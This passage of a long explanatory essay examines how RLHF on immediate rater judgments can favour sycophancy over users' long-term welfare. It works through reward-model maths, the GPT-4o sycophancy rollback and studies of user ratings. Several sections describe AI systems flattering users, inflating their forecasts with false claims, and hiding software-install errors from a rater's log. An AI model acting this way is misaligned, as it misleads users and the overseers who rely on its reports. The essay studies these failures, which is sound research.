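# Immediate feedback and long-term value in the training of AI models

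## How do judgments of single responses train a chat model, and what do they leave out?

Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude are AI systems that answer written requests in ordinary language. Developers make them in two stages. In pre-training, they adjust a very large statistical model until it predicts well which words come next in text from books, websites and other sources. The resulting model writes fluently but has no particular tendency to help anyone. Coyne (2026) notes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that it tends to reproduce the patterns of its training text, including harmful and biased speech. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant, and much of this stage relies on judgments of its responses. Somebody reads a response and records whether it is good, or whether it is better than another response to the same request.

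Judgments of single responses come from raters, who may be paid annotators, users pressing a button, or other AI models. These judgments are immediate feedback because raters give them on reading the response, before any consequences have appeared. At that point, a rater can tell whether a response is clear, courteous and to the point, but cannot observe delayed goods, which are benefits that come later, build up over many conversations, or consist in a pattern across a life. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) accuse developers of treating what users prefer in the moment as a reliable proxy for what benefits them over time. A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone optimizes in place of the one that matters. Assessing this accusation requires knowing how a judgment becomes a change in the model.

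### From a choice to a trained model

The method is older than chat models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied it to Atari games and simulated robots, one of which learned to do a backflip. People can recognise a backflip, but there is no handy formula for scoring one. Nor could a person score every attempt, since such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. So the team trained a second model to predict which of two clips people would prefer, and used its predictions to train the robot. Contractors in these experiments compared clips one to two seconds long and took three to five seconds over an average pair. The backflip needed about an hour of human feedback. Short clips suited this task because a backflip is brief and most of what makes one good or bad is visible.

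Responses in conversation are harder to judge. Suppose a woman has fallen out with her sister over who looks after their mother, and she describes the quarrel to a chatbot and asks what to do. The model produces two responses, and a rater picks one. Response A tells her that her anger is understandable and her sister is selfish, and offers a message she can send that night. Response B is also sympathetic, but asks what her sister might think they had agreed, and suggests phoning her.

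OpenAI used choices of this kind to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the researchers trained GPT-3, a pre-trained model, to imitate them. Second, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, which gave between 6 and 36 pairs to compare. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. Third, they adjusted the chat model by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, so that its responses scored higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

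What connects choices to scores is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If rA and rB are the scores of responses A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If 60 of every 100 raters would pick response A, the one with the ready-made message, setting the left side to 0.6 gives rA − rB = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. A 75% preference means a gap of 1.10, and a 90% preference means a gap of 2.20. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to chess players' Elo ratings, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. On that scale, a gap of 0.41 is about 70 points.

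The reward model learns to score responses from raters' choices, not from scores assigned by hand. For each recorded choice, the training procedure computes a loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the response the rater chose. With raters split 60 to 40, the average loss per choice is 0.673 for a gap of 0.41, 0.693 for a gap of zero and 0.927 for a gap of 2, so training moves the gap toward 0.41. In practice, no single pair gets a hundred raters. The reward model instead learns regularities from tens of thousands of prompts and then scores responses that no person has read.

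A score gap therefore measures how consistently raters choose one response over another, not how much the choice matters. If 90% of raters prefer a tidier layout, the gap is 2.20. If 60% prefer a response that happens to keep two sisters on speaking terms, the gap is only 0.41. Developers could ask raters how much they care. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) did let raters mark the strength of each preference, but left out the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight.

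In the reinforcement-learning step the chat model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the procedure makes high-scoring responses more probable. Without a brake, this could drive the chat model toward whatever odd text the reward model happens to overrate. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for straying from the starting point, so that the quantity to maximize is, on average,

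score − β × ln(q / p)

where p is the probability that the chat model gave to the response before this step, q is the probability that it gives now, and β sets how strict the penalty is. A response that has become twice as likely pays 0.69β, and only a sufficiently higher score makes up for it. The penalty limits how far the model moves. The direction comes from the raters' choices, and if those choices lean toward what shows at once, optimization will lean the same way.

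Immediate feedback evidently carries information about quality, since models trained on it score better with raters and on some other measures. Ouyang and colleagues report that raters preferred InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 85% of the time, and that raters who had produced none of the training data ranked the models in much the same way. InstructGPT also made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%) on tasks where a response should keep to the text supplied.

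But each round of this training consists of one prompt, one response and one score. The horizon, the period over which consequences count toward the training signal, ends when the response does. The score therefore cannot depend on whether the woman sent the message or how her sister reacted to it.

### Who judges, and with what in front of them

OpenAI's contractors judged responses to requests written mostly by other people, so they had to work out what the writer wanted. For a time they also marked whether a response was "potentially harmful". Ouyang and colleagues dropped that question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether a response contained violent content or denigrated a protected group. The change is sensible as measurement, since a rater can answer the narrower questions from the text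 alone. It is also a small example of how an evaluation can lose a question about consequences even when nobody thinks consequences are unimportant.

Anthropic's raters in 2022 were closer to real users. They held the conversations themselves, on any subject they liked, and at each turn chose between two responses and continued from the one they had chosen. They therefore judged the next turn of a conversation in light of the turns before it. A conversation typically produced about four comparisons, and the core dataset held 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 from sessions in which raters tried to provoke harmful responses. The researchers told raters that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that raters often preferred responses with web addresses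 that led nowhere, so the score can miss even an error that one click would expose.

Users can also rate responses with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two uses for these ratings. The company used them as an additional reward signal in an April 2025 update, which it withdrew within days. It also looks at them in small trials of candidate models, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Users have a large advantage over contractors because they are rating answers to their own problems. The woman knows things about her sister that no annotator could. But if she rates the response as soon as she has read it, she has not yet spoken to her sister.

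AI feedback replaces the human rater with a model. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), another Anthropic paper, the researchers show a "feedback model" a conversation, two possible responses labelled A and B, and one of 16 written principles drawn at random. One principle is to choose the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The researchers use the probability that the feedback model assigns to each letter as the label, and the rest of the training proceeds as in RLHF. They combined 182,831 AI comparisons on harmlessness with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness. When they had the feedback model reason step by step first, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and they got better results by confining the labels to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a label in that range corresponds to a score gap of at most 0.41 between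 the two responses.

An AI rater can make far more comparisons than a person can, but it judges from the same material. Denton and colleagues write that methods of this kind still generally deal with isolated outputs. A written principle can tell any rater, human or AI, to weigh long-term effects, but the rater then has to guess what they will be.

How bad that is depends on what one takes a rating to be. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' judgment, answering as the designers would if they had the time. They may give evidence about a fact, such as whether a statement is true or whether most people would find it offensive. Or they may have the authority, as a representative sample of the public, to decide how the system should behave. Benefits that come later are a problem for all three roles. The designers do not know how the sisters will get on either,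 and nobody can give evidence about something that has not happened yet. A representative panel might well have the authority to decide what a chatbot may say, but its vote does not make one woman's family life go well.

### Post-training in 2026

Developers have added considerably to this training process since 2022. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) names three types of reinforcement learning now in use. One is RLHF. Another bases rewards on automatic checks, mostly in mathematics and coding, where a program can compare an answer with a known solution. The newest uses rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria. An AI judge assesses a response against each criterion and combines the results into a single score. OpenAI describes combining reward signals for whether responses are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its written statement of intended behaviour, and liked by users.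 Some developers use direct preference optimization, which Coyne calls increasingly popular, to train the chat model directly on raters' choices without a separate reward model.

Human raters still help train chat models. Coyne still describes RLHF as the dominant technique of its kind. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, states that post-training now often includes synthetic data generated from written specifications, that human feedback remains central, and that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the company's crowd workers, and Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions preference data used during reinforcement learning. None of these documents gives the weight of each training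 signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a current model's manner comes from raters.

The newer signals don't obviously capture longer-term effects. A program that runs tests on code shows within seconds whether the code works, which is a real improvement on a rater who doesn't click the links. But a solution to a homework problem can be correct even if the student learns nothing from it. A rubric could include the user's long-term interests, but an AI judge that sees only the response would have to guess how it affects them.

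### Four ways a rater can miss a good

For many requests, none of this matters. If someone asks for a translation of a menu, her immediate verdict on it would still stand a year later. The woman's verdict on help with the quarrel might not, particularly if she comes back every Sunday, reports the week's events, and asks what to write next.

Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found groups of conversations in which users repeatedly asked for the exact words of romantic messages and appeared to send them unchanged. Some users of AI-drafted messages later expressed regret, with phrases like "it wasn't me". Even the most common severe pattern, in which a user might come away with distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Milder distortion is more common, and quarrels seem to make it more likely. An Anthropic analysis of 2026,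 quoted by Simon Willison, used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy, meaning agreement, praise or validation that the facts or the user's interests do not warrant. It found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships.

The simplest way to misjudge a response is to rate it before the deciding fact is known. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eight people a browser extension for two weeks that asked them to rate chatbot responses, and to rate them again after some later event. One participant had repeated a chatbot's account of a workplace policy to colleagues with complete confidence, until one of them pointed out that the policy was no longer in force. Another described a recipe from outside the rated conversations, which they had needed YouTube to follow and which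 made a disappointing meal. Eight people are too few to show how often this happens, but in both cases the response's quality was fixed from the start, and one later check was enough to reveal it. In the quarrel, that check comes on Monday, when the sister answers the message.

Waiting until Monday does not help when the effect of any one response is too small to detect. A student who has a chatbot solve one exercise loses almost nothing, but if she does this two hundred times, she may be unable to solve exercises herself. A rater comparing a full solution with a hint on any given day sees the convenience of the solution, but the harm to the student's skill is too small to notice. Because the reward model learns only from which response raters choose, a harm that never changes a choice never affects the scores, however large it becomes in total. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study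 of cancer specialists whose productivity rose early on while their expertise gradually eroded. They add weaker recall, emotional dependence and a lower tolerance for friction with other people as possible results of long use, but grant that training on immediate preferences is not the only cause. Benefits can accumulate in the same way, for instance for someone who rehearses hard conversations with a chatbot before having them. Losing a skill is also not always harmful. Sharma and colleagues give the example of navigation by the stars, which a person with satellite positioning can forget without having less control over her life. After twenty Sundays the woman may be unable to write her sister a difficult message without help, and how much that matters depends on what the ability did for her.

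Patience, honesty and good judgment are more than skills. A person can have a skill and not use it, but a patient person is disposed to notice, feel and act in a certain way without being told to. Aristotle held that people acquire such dispositions by practice, becoming patient by acting patiently when it is hard. One name for this process is "character formation". The woman grows more patient with her sister by hearing her out and admitting her own share of the blame, and nobody can do these things for her. Suppose the chatbot writes a generous, honest apology for her. It is an excellent response, and a rater who compares texts is right to prefer it, but she gets less practice than if she had struggled to write a clumsy apology herself. Delay is therefore only part of the difficulty, because even when the rater judges the response, its quality can differ from how much good it does her.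 To see that difference, the rater would have to look at what she does without a chatbot instead of at the responses.

Some goods also don't belong to any particular moment. Two lives can have equal numbers of good and bad years, but in one the bad years come first and in the other they come last. Many people would call the life that improves the better one, though a sum over the years would be the same for both. Similarly, a quarrel that leads to a closer friendship between the sisters ten years later has a different place in their lives than it would if they never spoke again. Nobody can know which of these outcomes the message from that first Sunday will be part of until much more has happened. Sharma and colleagues describe a related drift, in which someone who acts on distorted beliefs or on values not her own ends up in circumstances that reflect them, and may not realize it for a long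 time.

"Delayed welfare" here covers late facts and accumulated effects, which are ordinary benefits and harms that arrive after the judgment. "Flourishing", a common translation of Aristotle's *eudaimonia*, is broader. It means a life that goes well as a whole, in which a person exercises her capacities well, so it also includes her character and the shape of her life.

How much a rater misses also depends on what well-being is, and philosophers disagree about that. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and is free of suffering, so a delayed good is pleasure that comes later, and patience counts only for the pleasure it brings. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants, or would want if she knew the facts, and months of conversation with a chatbot may change what she wants. Objective-list theorists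 hold that some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for a person whether or not she enjoys or wants them. If they are right, the woman could look back after ten years without hearing from her sister, feel content with every message the chatbot wrote for her, and still have lost something that was good for her.

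## Why would training on immediate judgments favour some values over others?

A rater who cannot see a benefit does not necessarily push a model away from it. If raters knew nothing about what keeps sisters on speaking terms and chose between responses for unrelated reasons, training on their choices would leave the model about as good for family peace as before. Immediate feedback works against delayed benefits only if raters' errors are systematically biased against those benefits, and this has to be shown.

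The argument that training on immediate judgments favours some values over others has three steps. Raters prefer some feature of a response, such as agreement with the user. Training makes that feature more common. The feature then harms a long-term good, or replaces something that would have served it. Each of these claims can be false. Raters may not prefer the feature, or the model may produce it too rarely for training to reinforce it much. The feature may also be harmless, as courtesy usually is, or exactly what the user needs, as comfort may be for someone newly bereaved who asks for it.

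Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give an example in which all three claims look plausible. Someone keeps asking a chatbot about a romantic interest who sends mixed signals. A rater comparing single responses will tend to prefer the comforting answer that the other person is probably just busy. That answer is fine once, but repeated over weeks it can delay an honest look at the situation. Anderson and colleagues accept that immediate preference remains a reasonable objective for summarization, coding and retrieval. They object to using it for requests where what a person likes to hear often differs from what serves her.

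### From a slight preference to a strong habit

The amplification follows from the quantity that RLHF maximizes, the average of score − β × ln(q / p), where p and q are a response's probabilities before and after training and β is the strictness of the penalty for straying. Write r for the score, take a single prompt, and suppose that training finds the best possible set of probabilities. At that point, moving a sliver of probability from one response to another gains nothing, so r − β × ln(q / p) must equal the same constant c for every response. Solving for q gives

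q = p × exp((r − c) / β)

The constant only makes the probabilities add up to one, so q is proportional to p × exp(r/β). With λ = 1/β, this becomes p × exp(λr), where λ measures optimization pressure. At λ = 0 the model is unchanged, and a weaker penalty means a larger λ.

If 60 of every 100 raters prefer the response with the ready-made message to the other response about the quarrel, its score is higher by ln 1.5. If the untrained model was equally likely to write either, the odds in favour of the ready-made message after training are 1.5 to the power λ. At λ = 1, the model splits 60 to 40, as the raters did. At λ = 10, the odds are about 58 to 1, and the model writes the ready-made message 98% of the time, so the response that 40% of raters preferred almost disappears.

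Now let V stand for a delayed good, measured as the benefit that a response eventually brings. Its expected value under the trained model is the sum of p × V × exp(λr) over all responses, divided by the sum of p × exp(λr). Differentiating with respect to λ gives

rate of change of E[V] = E[V × r] − E[V] × E[r] = Cov(V, r)

where E stands for the average over the responses the model would give at that level of pressure. The right-hand side is the covariance of V and r, which is positive if higher-scoring responses tend to do more good and negative if they tend to do less. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this for any bounded feature of a response, though they write β for what is λ here.

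If the covariance in the formula is zero, training neglects the delayed good, and V stays roughly where it was. Training lowers V only if the covariance is negative. If it is positive, V rises even though no rater observed it, as presumably happens when raters reward a clear explanation and the reader remembers it a month later. The fact that raters cannot see long-term welfare therefore shows at most that training neglects it, not that training reduces it.

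### Three replies to the same woman

A narrow preference can have a large effect, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the model has three possible replies to the woman who has quarrelled with her sister, all equally likely at first. Flattery tells her that she is right and her sister is selfish (r = 1, V = −1). Kind candour sympathizes, but points out what her sister may have been thinking (r = 0.8, V = 1). Bluntness makes the same point without the sympathy (r = 0, V = 1). Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these values of r mean that 55% of raters prefer flattery to kind candour, and 73% prefer flattery to bluntness.

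The average of V × r is −0.07, and the product of the two averages is 0.33 × 0.6 = 0.20. The covariance is therefore −0.27, so V starts to fall as soon as training begins. The last two rows of the table use the same numbers, except that the score of kind candour is 1.2 instead of 0.8.

| Score of kind candour | λ | Flattery | Kind candour | Bluntness | Expected V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.33 |
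| 0.8 | 1 | 46% | 37% | 17% | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 88% | 12% | under 0.01% | −0.76 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 39% | 47% | 14% | 0.23 |
| 1.2 | 10 | 12% | 88% | under 0.01% | 0.76 |

With the higher score, the share of raters who prefer kind candour to flattery rises from 45% to 55%, which raises the expected benefit at λ = 10 from −0.76 to +0.76.

Even with the higher score, expected V falls before it rises. The covariance is negative at first (−0.18) because bluntness is beneficial but scores badly. Expected V reaches a low of 0.22 at about λ = 1.3 and returns to its starting value only at about λ = 3.4. Shapira and colleagues construct a similar case to show that the direction of drift can reverse as pressure grows. Under light pressure, every response influences the drift roughly in proportion to its initial probability, whereas under heavy pressure the highest-scoring response displaces the rest, even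 if it was rare at first.

Under heavy optimization pressure, the result depends on whether the most pleasing response the model can write is also a good one. If developers can get the model to express candour more kindly, so that raters like it slightly better than flattery, the same optimization that favoured flattery will favour candour, without raters having to predict long-term effects. This won't help where the part of a response that pleases raters is also the part that does harm.

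### How often do raters reward agreement?

Shapira and colleagues trace the drift back to the raters' choices. They consider a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and pair each response that agrees with each response that corrects it. For every pair, they convert the share of raters who prefer agreement into log-odds, then average over the pairs. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model gives agreement a higher mean score than correction exactly when this average is positive.

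A reward model can score agreement below correction even when raters choose agreement in most comparisons. Suppose raters prefer an agreeing response to a correction 60% of the time in nine out of ten cases, but in the tenth the flattery is so blatant that they prefer it only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the reward model scores it slightly below correction. Raters' consistent rejection of the worst flattery can therefore outweigh a mild general preference for flattery, at least under light optimisation pressure.

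Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by taking factual questions and adding either a user's mistaken guess or a challenge to the model's first answer ("Are you sure?"). For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsements scored higher on average for about 30–40% of prompts, and the corrections scored higher for the majority.

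The researchers then tested whether optimizing for a reward amplifies the reward model's lean. They drew several responses to each prompt from a different model and kept the one with the highest score, which is a form of optimization. As the number of draws grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where the reward model leaned toward agreement and decreased on the others. This is good evidence that optimization strengthens an existing lean in either direction. It is weaker evidence about advice, because a reward model can learn to recognize the answers to trivia questions. A quarrel over who looks after a mother has no comparable answer, so there may be less to offset a lean toward agreement.

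Training amplifies responses the model already gives, so its effect also depends on how often the model agreed with users beforehand. If every response either agrees with the user or corrects them, the size of the shift is proportional to a × (1 − a), where a is the share that agreed before training. This product is 0.25 for a model that agreed half the time and about 0.01 for one that agreed once in a hundred times. A model that is already confident of the facts, whatever the user believes, should therefore drift much less.

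Who rates the responses may matter too. A rater can favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because she shares the mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this preference for agreement is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, but they do not test this. If they are right, the users who know most about their own circumstances are also the most likely to reward a response for taking their side. The theory behind all these results assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect optimization, which real training does not have.

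### Rating a response means forecasting its effects

A rater who judges whether advice is helpful is in effect predicting what will happen if someone follows it, and the response she is judging can influence her prediction.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call what she reports a "foresight value". In simplified form,

foresight value = sum over situations s of b(s) × U(s)

where b(s) is the probability that she gives to situation s after reading the response, and U(s) is the benefit she should expect if s is the true situation, given how the person will then act. An honest response can raise this value only by helping the person act better. A misleading one can raise it by changing b(s), with no improvement in anybody's life. Liang and colleagues call the resulting pattern "positive illusion". The model invents or exaggerates good points and leaves out or plays down bad ones.

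In one example, a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three on offer has it. Buying a television that fails her requirement scores −1, buying nothing scores 0, and buying the cheapest suitable one scores 1. An honest chatbot tells her that none of the televisions qualifies, so she buys nothing and scores 0. A chatbot that falsely says two of them qualify leads her to expect as much as 1, but she ends up with −1. If she rates the conversation before the television arrives, she will rate the false answer higher. This problem motivated the experiments with hindsight feedback, in which raters learn of the consequences before they judge.

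Inflated forecasts don't always drive the delayed good down. Suppose the score equals the forecast, and write the forecast as V + I, where I is the amount by which the response inflates it. Then

Cov(V, r) = Var(V) + Cov(V, I)

The first term on the right, the variance of V, is never negative. It reflects what the rater correctly perceives about which responses do more good. V falls only if worse responses inflate the forecast more than better ones do, by enough to outweigh that information. This requires responses to differ more in how much they inflate the forecast than in how much good they do. If one response recommends a dangerous drug combination and another warns against it, the real difference is large and a rater with some knowledge will probably get it right. Solving one homework exercise for a student reduces their skill so little that a slight impression of understanding the topic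 could easily outweigh the loss in the rater's judgment. Training on immediate judgments is therefore especially likely to undervalue goods that build up over hundreds of conversations.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) showed earlier, in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, that the same problem can arise when raters see only part of what an AI system has already done, so it is not limited to future effects. In their example, an assistant installs software and the rater reads a log. The assistant can add a command that suppresses error messages. When the log doesn't mention a package, the rater cannot tell whether the installation failed and the error was hidden, or the assistant never attempted it. If she thinks concealment unlikely, she prefers a log that omits the package to one that shows the error, and training on her judgments makes concealment more common.

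With unlimited comparisons, RLHF in this setting favours the behaviour that looks best to raters, given what they believe. Lang and colleagues prove that if this behaviour isn't really the best, and the same events always look the same to the rater, at least one of two faults must appear. In "deceptive inflation", the rater overestimates the results by more than she would have under the best behaviour, which makes the system's behaviour look better to her. In "overjustification", the system corrects the rater's underestimate but gives up more than the correction is worth. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard he has worked, when fifteen minutes would have left time to discuss what to do next.

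Both faults can also appear in a response about the quarrel. The response can inflate the forecast by assuring the woman that her sister will understand as soon as she reads the message. Or it can list careful-sounding considerations that make it look thorough, when suggesting a phone call would have done more good. The model need not intend to deceive in either case, because training leads it to repeat what raters approved.

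Lang and colleagues point out that a rater who knew exactly how the system tends to behave, and reasoned perfectly, would discount a reassuring log by the right amount. They call this case unrealistic. Developers could instead correct for what raters cannot see. In four small simulations, ordinary training never found the best behaviour, while training with such a correction found it three times, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. The correction is limited when goods are delayed. If two outcomes always look the same to a rater, developers can learn from her choices only how she values them on average, however many choices she makes. For example, on the Sunday when she rates the message, a friendship that will last ten years looks the same as one that will end after two.

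### Measured and unmeasured work

Economists have studied a related problem in the design of pay. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom consider a worker who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A bonus for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others, because the worker's time and attention are limited. If the worker cares how much he works but not which task he works on, even a small bonus for one task will draw all his effort to it. Holmström and Milgrom discuss teachers paid according to their pupils' test scores, who may drill what the test covers and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. When the unmeasured work is important enough, the employer may do best to pay a flat wage, even if the other work can be measured perfectly.

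The result has to be adapted for a chat model, which does not get tired. Space in a response is limited, as are the user's time and attention, and some things a response might do exclude others. For example, it cannot give a student the full solution and also leave her to find it, or give a woman a finished message to her sister and also leave her to write it herself. In such cases, rewarding the immediately visible benefit displaces the delayed one, even if the response contains no falsehood or flattery. Anderson and colleagues describe the outcome as a model that defaults to the role of a "compliant concierge", carrying out requests even when the person would be better served by a coach who questions them.

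When the measured and unmeasured goods support each other, rewarding the first also brings more of the second. For example, a well-ordered explanation is both pleasant to read and easier to learn from. The multitask result therefore doesn't show that the covariance is negative in general, but it does give reason to expect a negative covariance when the delayed good depends on the user's own effort or discomfort and the immediate good comes from sparing her that.

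The counterpart to the flat wage is a strict penalty for straying from the starting model. It is a weak incentive because it keeps the model close to where it started, whatever the raters prefer. In the three-reply example with the lower score for kind candour, the expected benefit is 0.09 if training stops at λ = 1 and −0.76 if it goes on to λ = 10. But a strict penalty also prevents much of the improvement that raters judge correctly, such as following instructions and making fewer things up.

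### Does the favoured feature do the harm?

The remaining claim, that what raters like damages what they cannot see, is empirical and is the main subject of the paper by Denton and colleagues. They use "alignment myopia" to mean a narrow focus on immediate preferences and too little attention to later consequences. They review research on thinking, relationships, emotions, and identity and agency, and in each area they compare the benefit a user notices at once with a harm that may come with long use.

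In each pair, the quality that earns a good rating is also the suspected source of the harm. Handing over a mental task spares a person effort, but that effort keeps the ability in practice. A companion that never gets angry or has needs of its own is restful, but time spent with it gives little practice in dealing with people who do. A person who asks a chatbot to interpret her feelings may gain insight, but she may also come to trust her own judgment less if she does so every time. If Denton and colleagues are right about this, the covariance between score and delayed good is negative across a wide range of ordinary uses, and phrasing responses more kindly will not change that.

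Anderson and colleagues claim only that training on immediate preferences can make these harms worse or more likely, so it is unclear how much of their evidence bears on training. For example, cancer specialists' expertise eroded over a year of working with AI, but a system trained only on whether its answers were correct, not on raters' approval, might have taken over the same work and had the same effect. The specialists may have lost skill simply because they had a capable assistant. Commercial pressures are another possible cause of the harms. As Anderson and colleagues note, usage-based pricing and retention targets also reward fast, easy conversations that keep people coming back.

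To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare models that differ only in how raters judged their responses, and follow users long enough to see a difference. Studies of heavy chatbot users, and even experiments that give AI to some people and withhold it from others, measure only the effect of the whole product.

A rater's immediate approval can also be right, because what pleases people at the time sometimes benefits them later. Denton and colleagues cite research in which rehearsing a difficult conversation with a chatbot made people more confident in the real one. They also cite findings that AI companions reduced chronic loneliness among people who already had a moderate number of social ties.

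Training on approval is more responsible for flattery than for convenience. A competent assistant saves people effort however its developers trained it, but it doesn't need to tell them they are right. Denton and colleagues cite research linking sycophantic responses to people feeling less responsible for a conflict and less willing to repair the relationship. If raters prefer such a response when the woman describes her quarrel, they reward the assistant for making her less likely to phone her sister.

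## Do approval signals reward responses that users later regret?

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT‑4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that had made it noticeably sycophantic. According to two accounts the company then published, users' approval had helped to train the updated model and had also persuaded OpenAI to release it.

### An update that users liked

OpenAI says the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, newer data, and memory of what users had told ChatGPT before. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the company considers useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. When a reward combines several signals, adding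 one that favours agreement reduces the influence of any that discourage it. The updated model flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. The results of these offline evaluations generally looked good. The company also gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. But a few of its expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, and some were worried by its changed tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but nobody had asked the testers to look for it, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI released the model despite the testers' concerns because the users who had tried it were positive, and later described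 this as the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal because it also measured users' approval, and a model trained to win approval should do well on such a measure whether or not it serves users better. The expert testers also judged responses immediately, but against OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy. This kind of sycophancy was visible in the responses themselves, so detecting it did not take months.

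OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday the model was clearly behaving badly. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Under its revised release process, behavioural problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality can now stop a release even when A/B tests look good. OpenAI also added tests for sycophancy, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned an optional trial phase for users who want to comment on a model before its release. It admitted that it had not made personal advice a primary focus, although many people had come to use ChatGPT for it.

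OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the earlier account, assigns blame more firmly than the later one. It states that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and will weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. The later account gives only an early assessment that each change may have played a part and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. Neither account compares versions of the model trained with and without the thumbs ratings, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown. The episode also provides little evidence about regret, because most users had the model for only a few days. The plan to weight long-term satisfaction assumes that people eventually become dissatisfied with responses that harmed them.

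### How people rate conversations that could mislead them

A study of 1.5 million Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues provides some evidence on that assumption. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not true to her own values, or her actions conflict with those values. Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what someone values or what she did next, so the study mostly measures disempowerment potential, which is the potential for a conversation to have one of these effects. In the quarrel between the sisters, a chatbot could distort the woman's beliefs by confirming that her sister is a narcissist. It could distort her value judgments by declaring that she owes her sister nothing, and her actions by writing a message that she sends without considering whether she means it.

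The conversations came from one week in December 2025. A small AI model filtered out those that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical requests, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. Over 95% of its grades were within one level of human grades. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a grader that regularly confused mild with moderate cases could still meet it.

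Severe cases were rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic. Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development. When beliefs were at risk, Claude had most often endorsed what the user already thought and had seldom invented something false.

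To find out how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues graded another 563,612 interactions that people had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of all these interactions. For each of the three kinds of distortion, the rate was higher among conversations with moderate or severe potential, and this pattern held across subjects.

Timing may explain some of the difference. The share of ratings that were thumbs-up rose from an average of about 78% in the months up to May 2025 to about 83% from June onward, and conversations with disempowerment potential became more common over the same period. These conversations would therefore have had a slightly higher thumbs-up rate than the overall average even if users had rated them the same as other conversations from the same month.

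Each rating also applied to a whole conversation, so it is unclear what the user approved of, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful response. Someone in distress may press thumbs-up because the chatbot was patient with her for an hour, not because it agreed that her sister is a narcissist. The people who leave ratings are self-selected, and they probably rate unusually good and unusually bad conversations more often than ordinary ones. Still, the disempowering features did not put users off enough to lower their ratings, so training on these ratings alone would do little to discourage such responses.

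### When people acted on the advice

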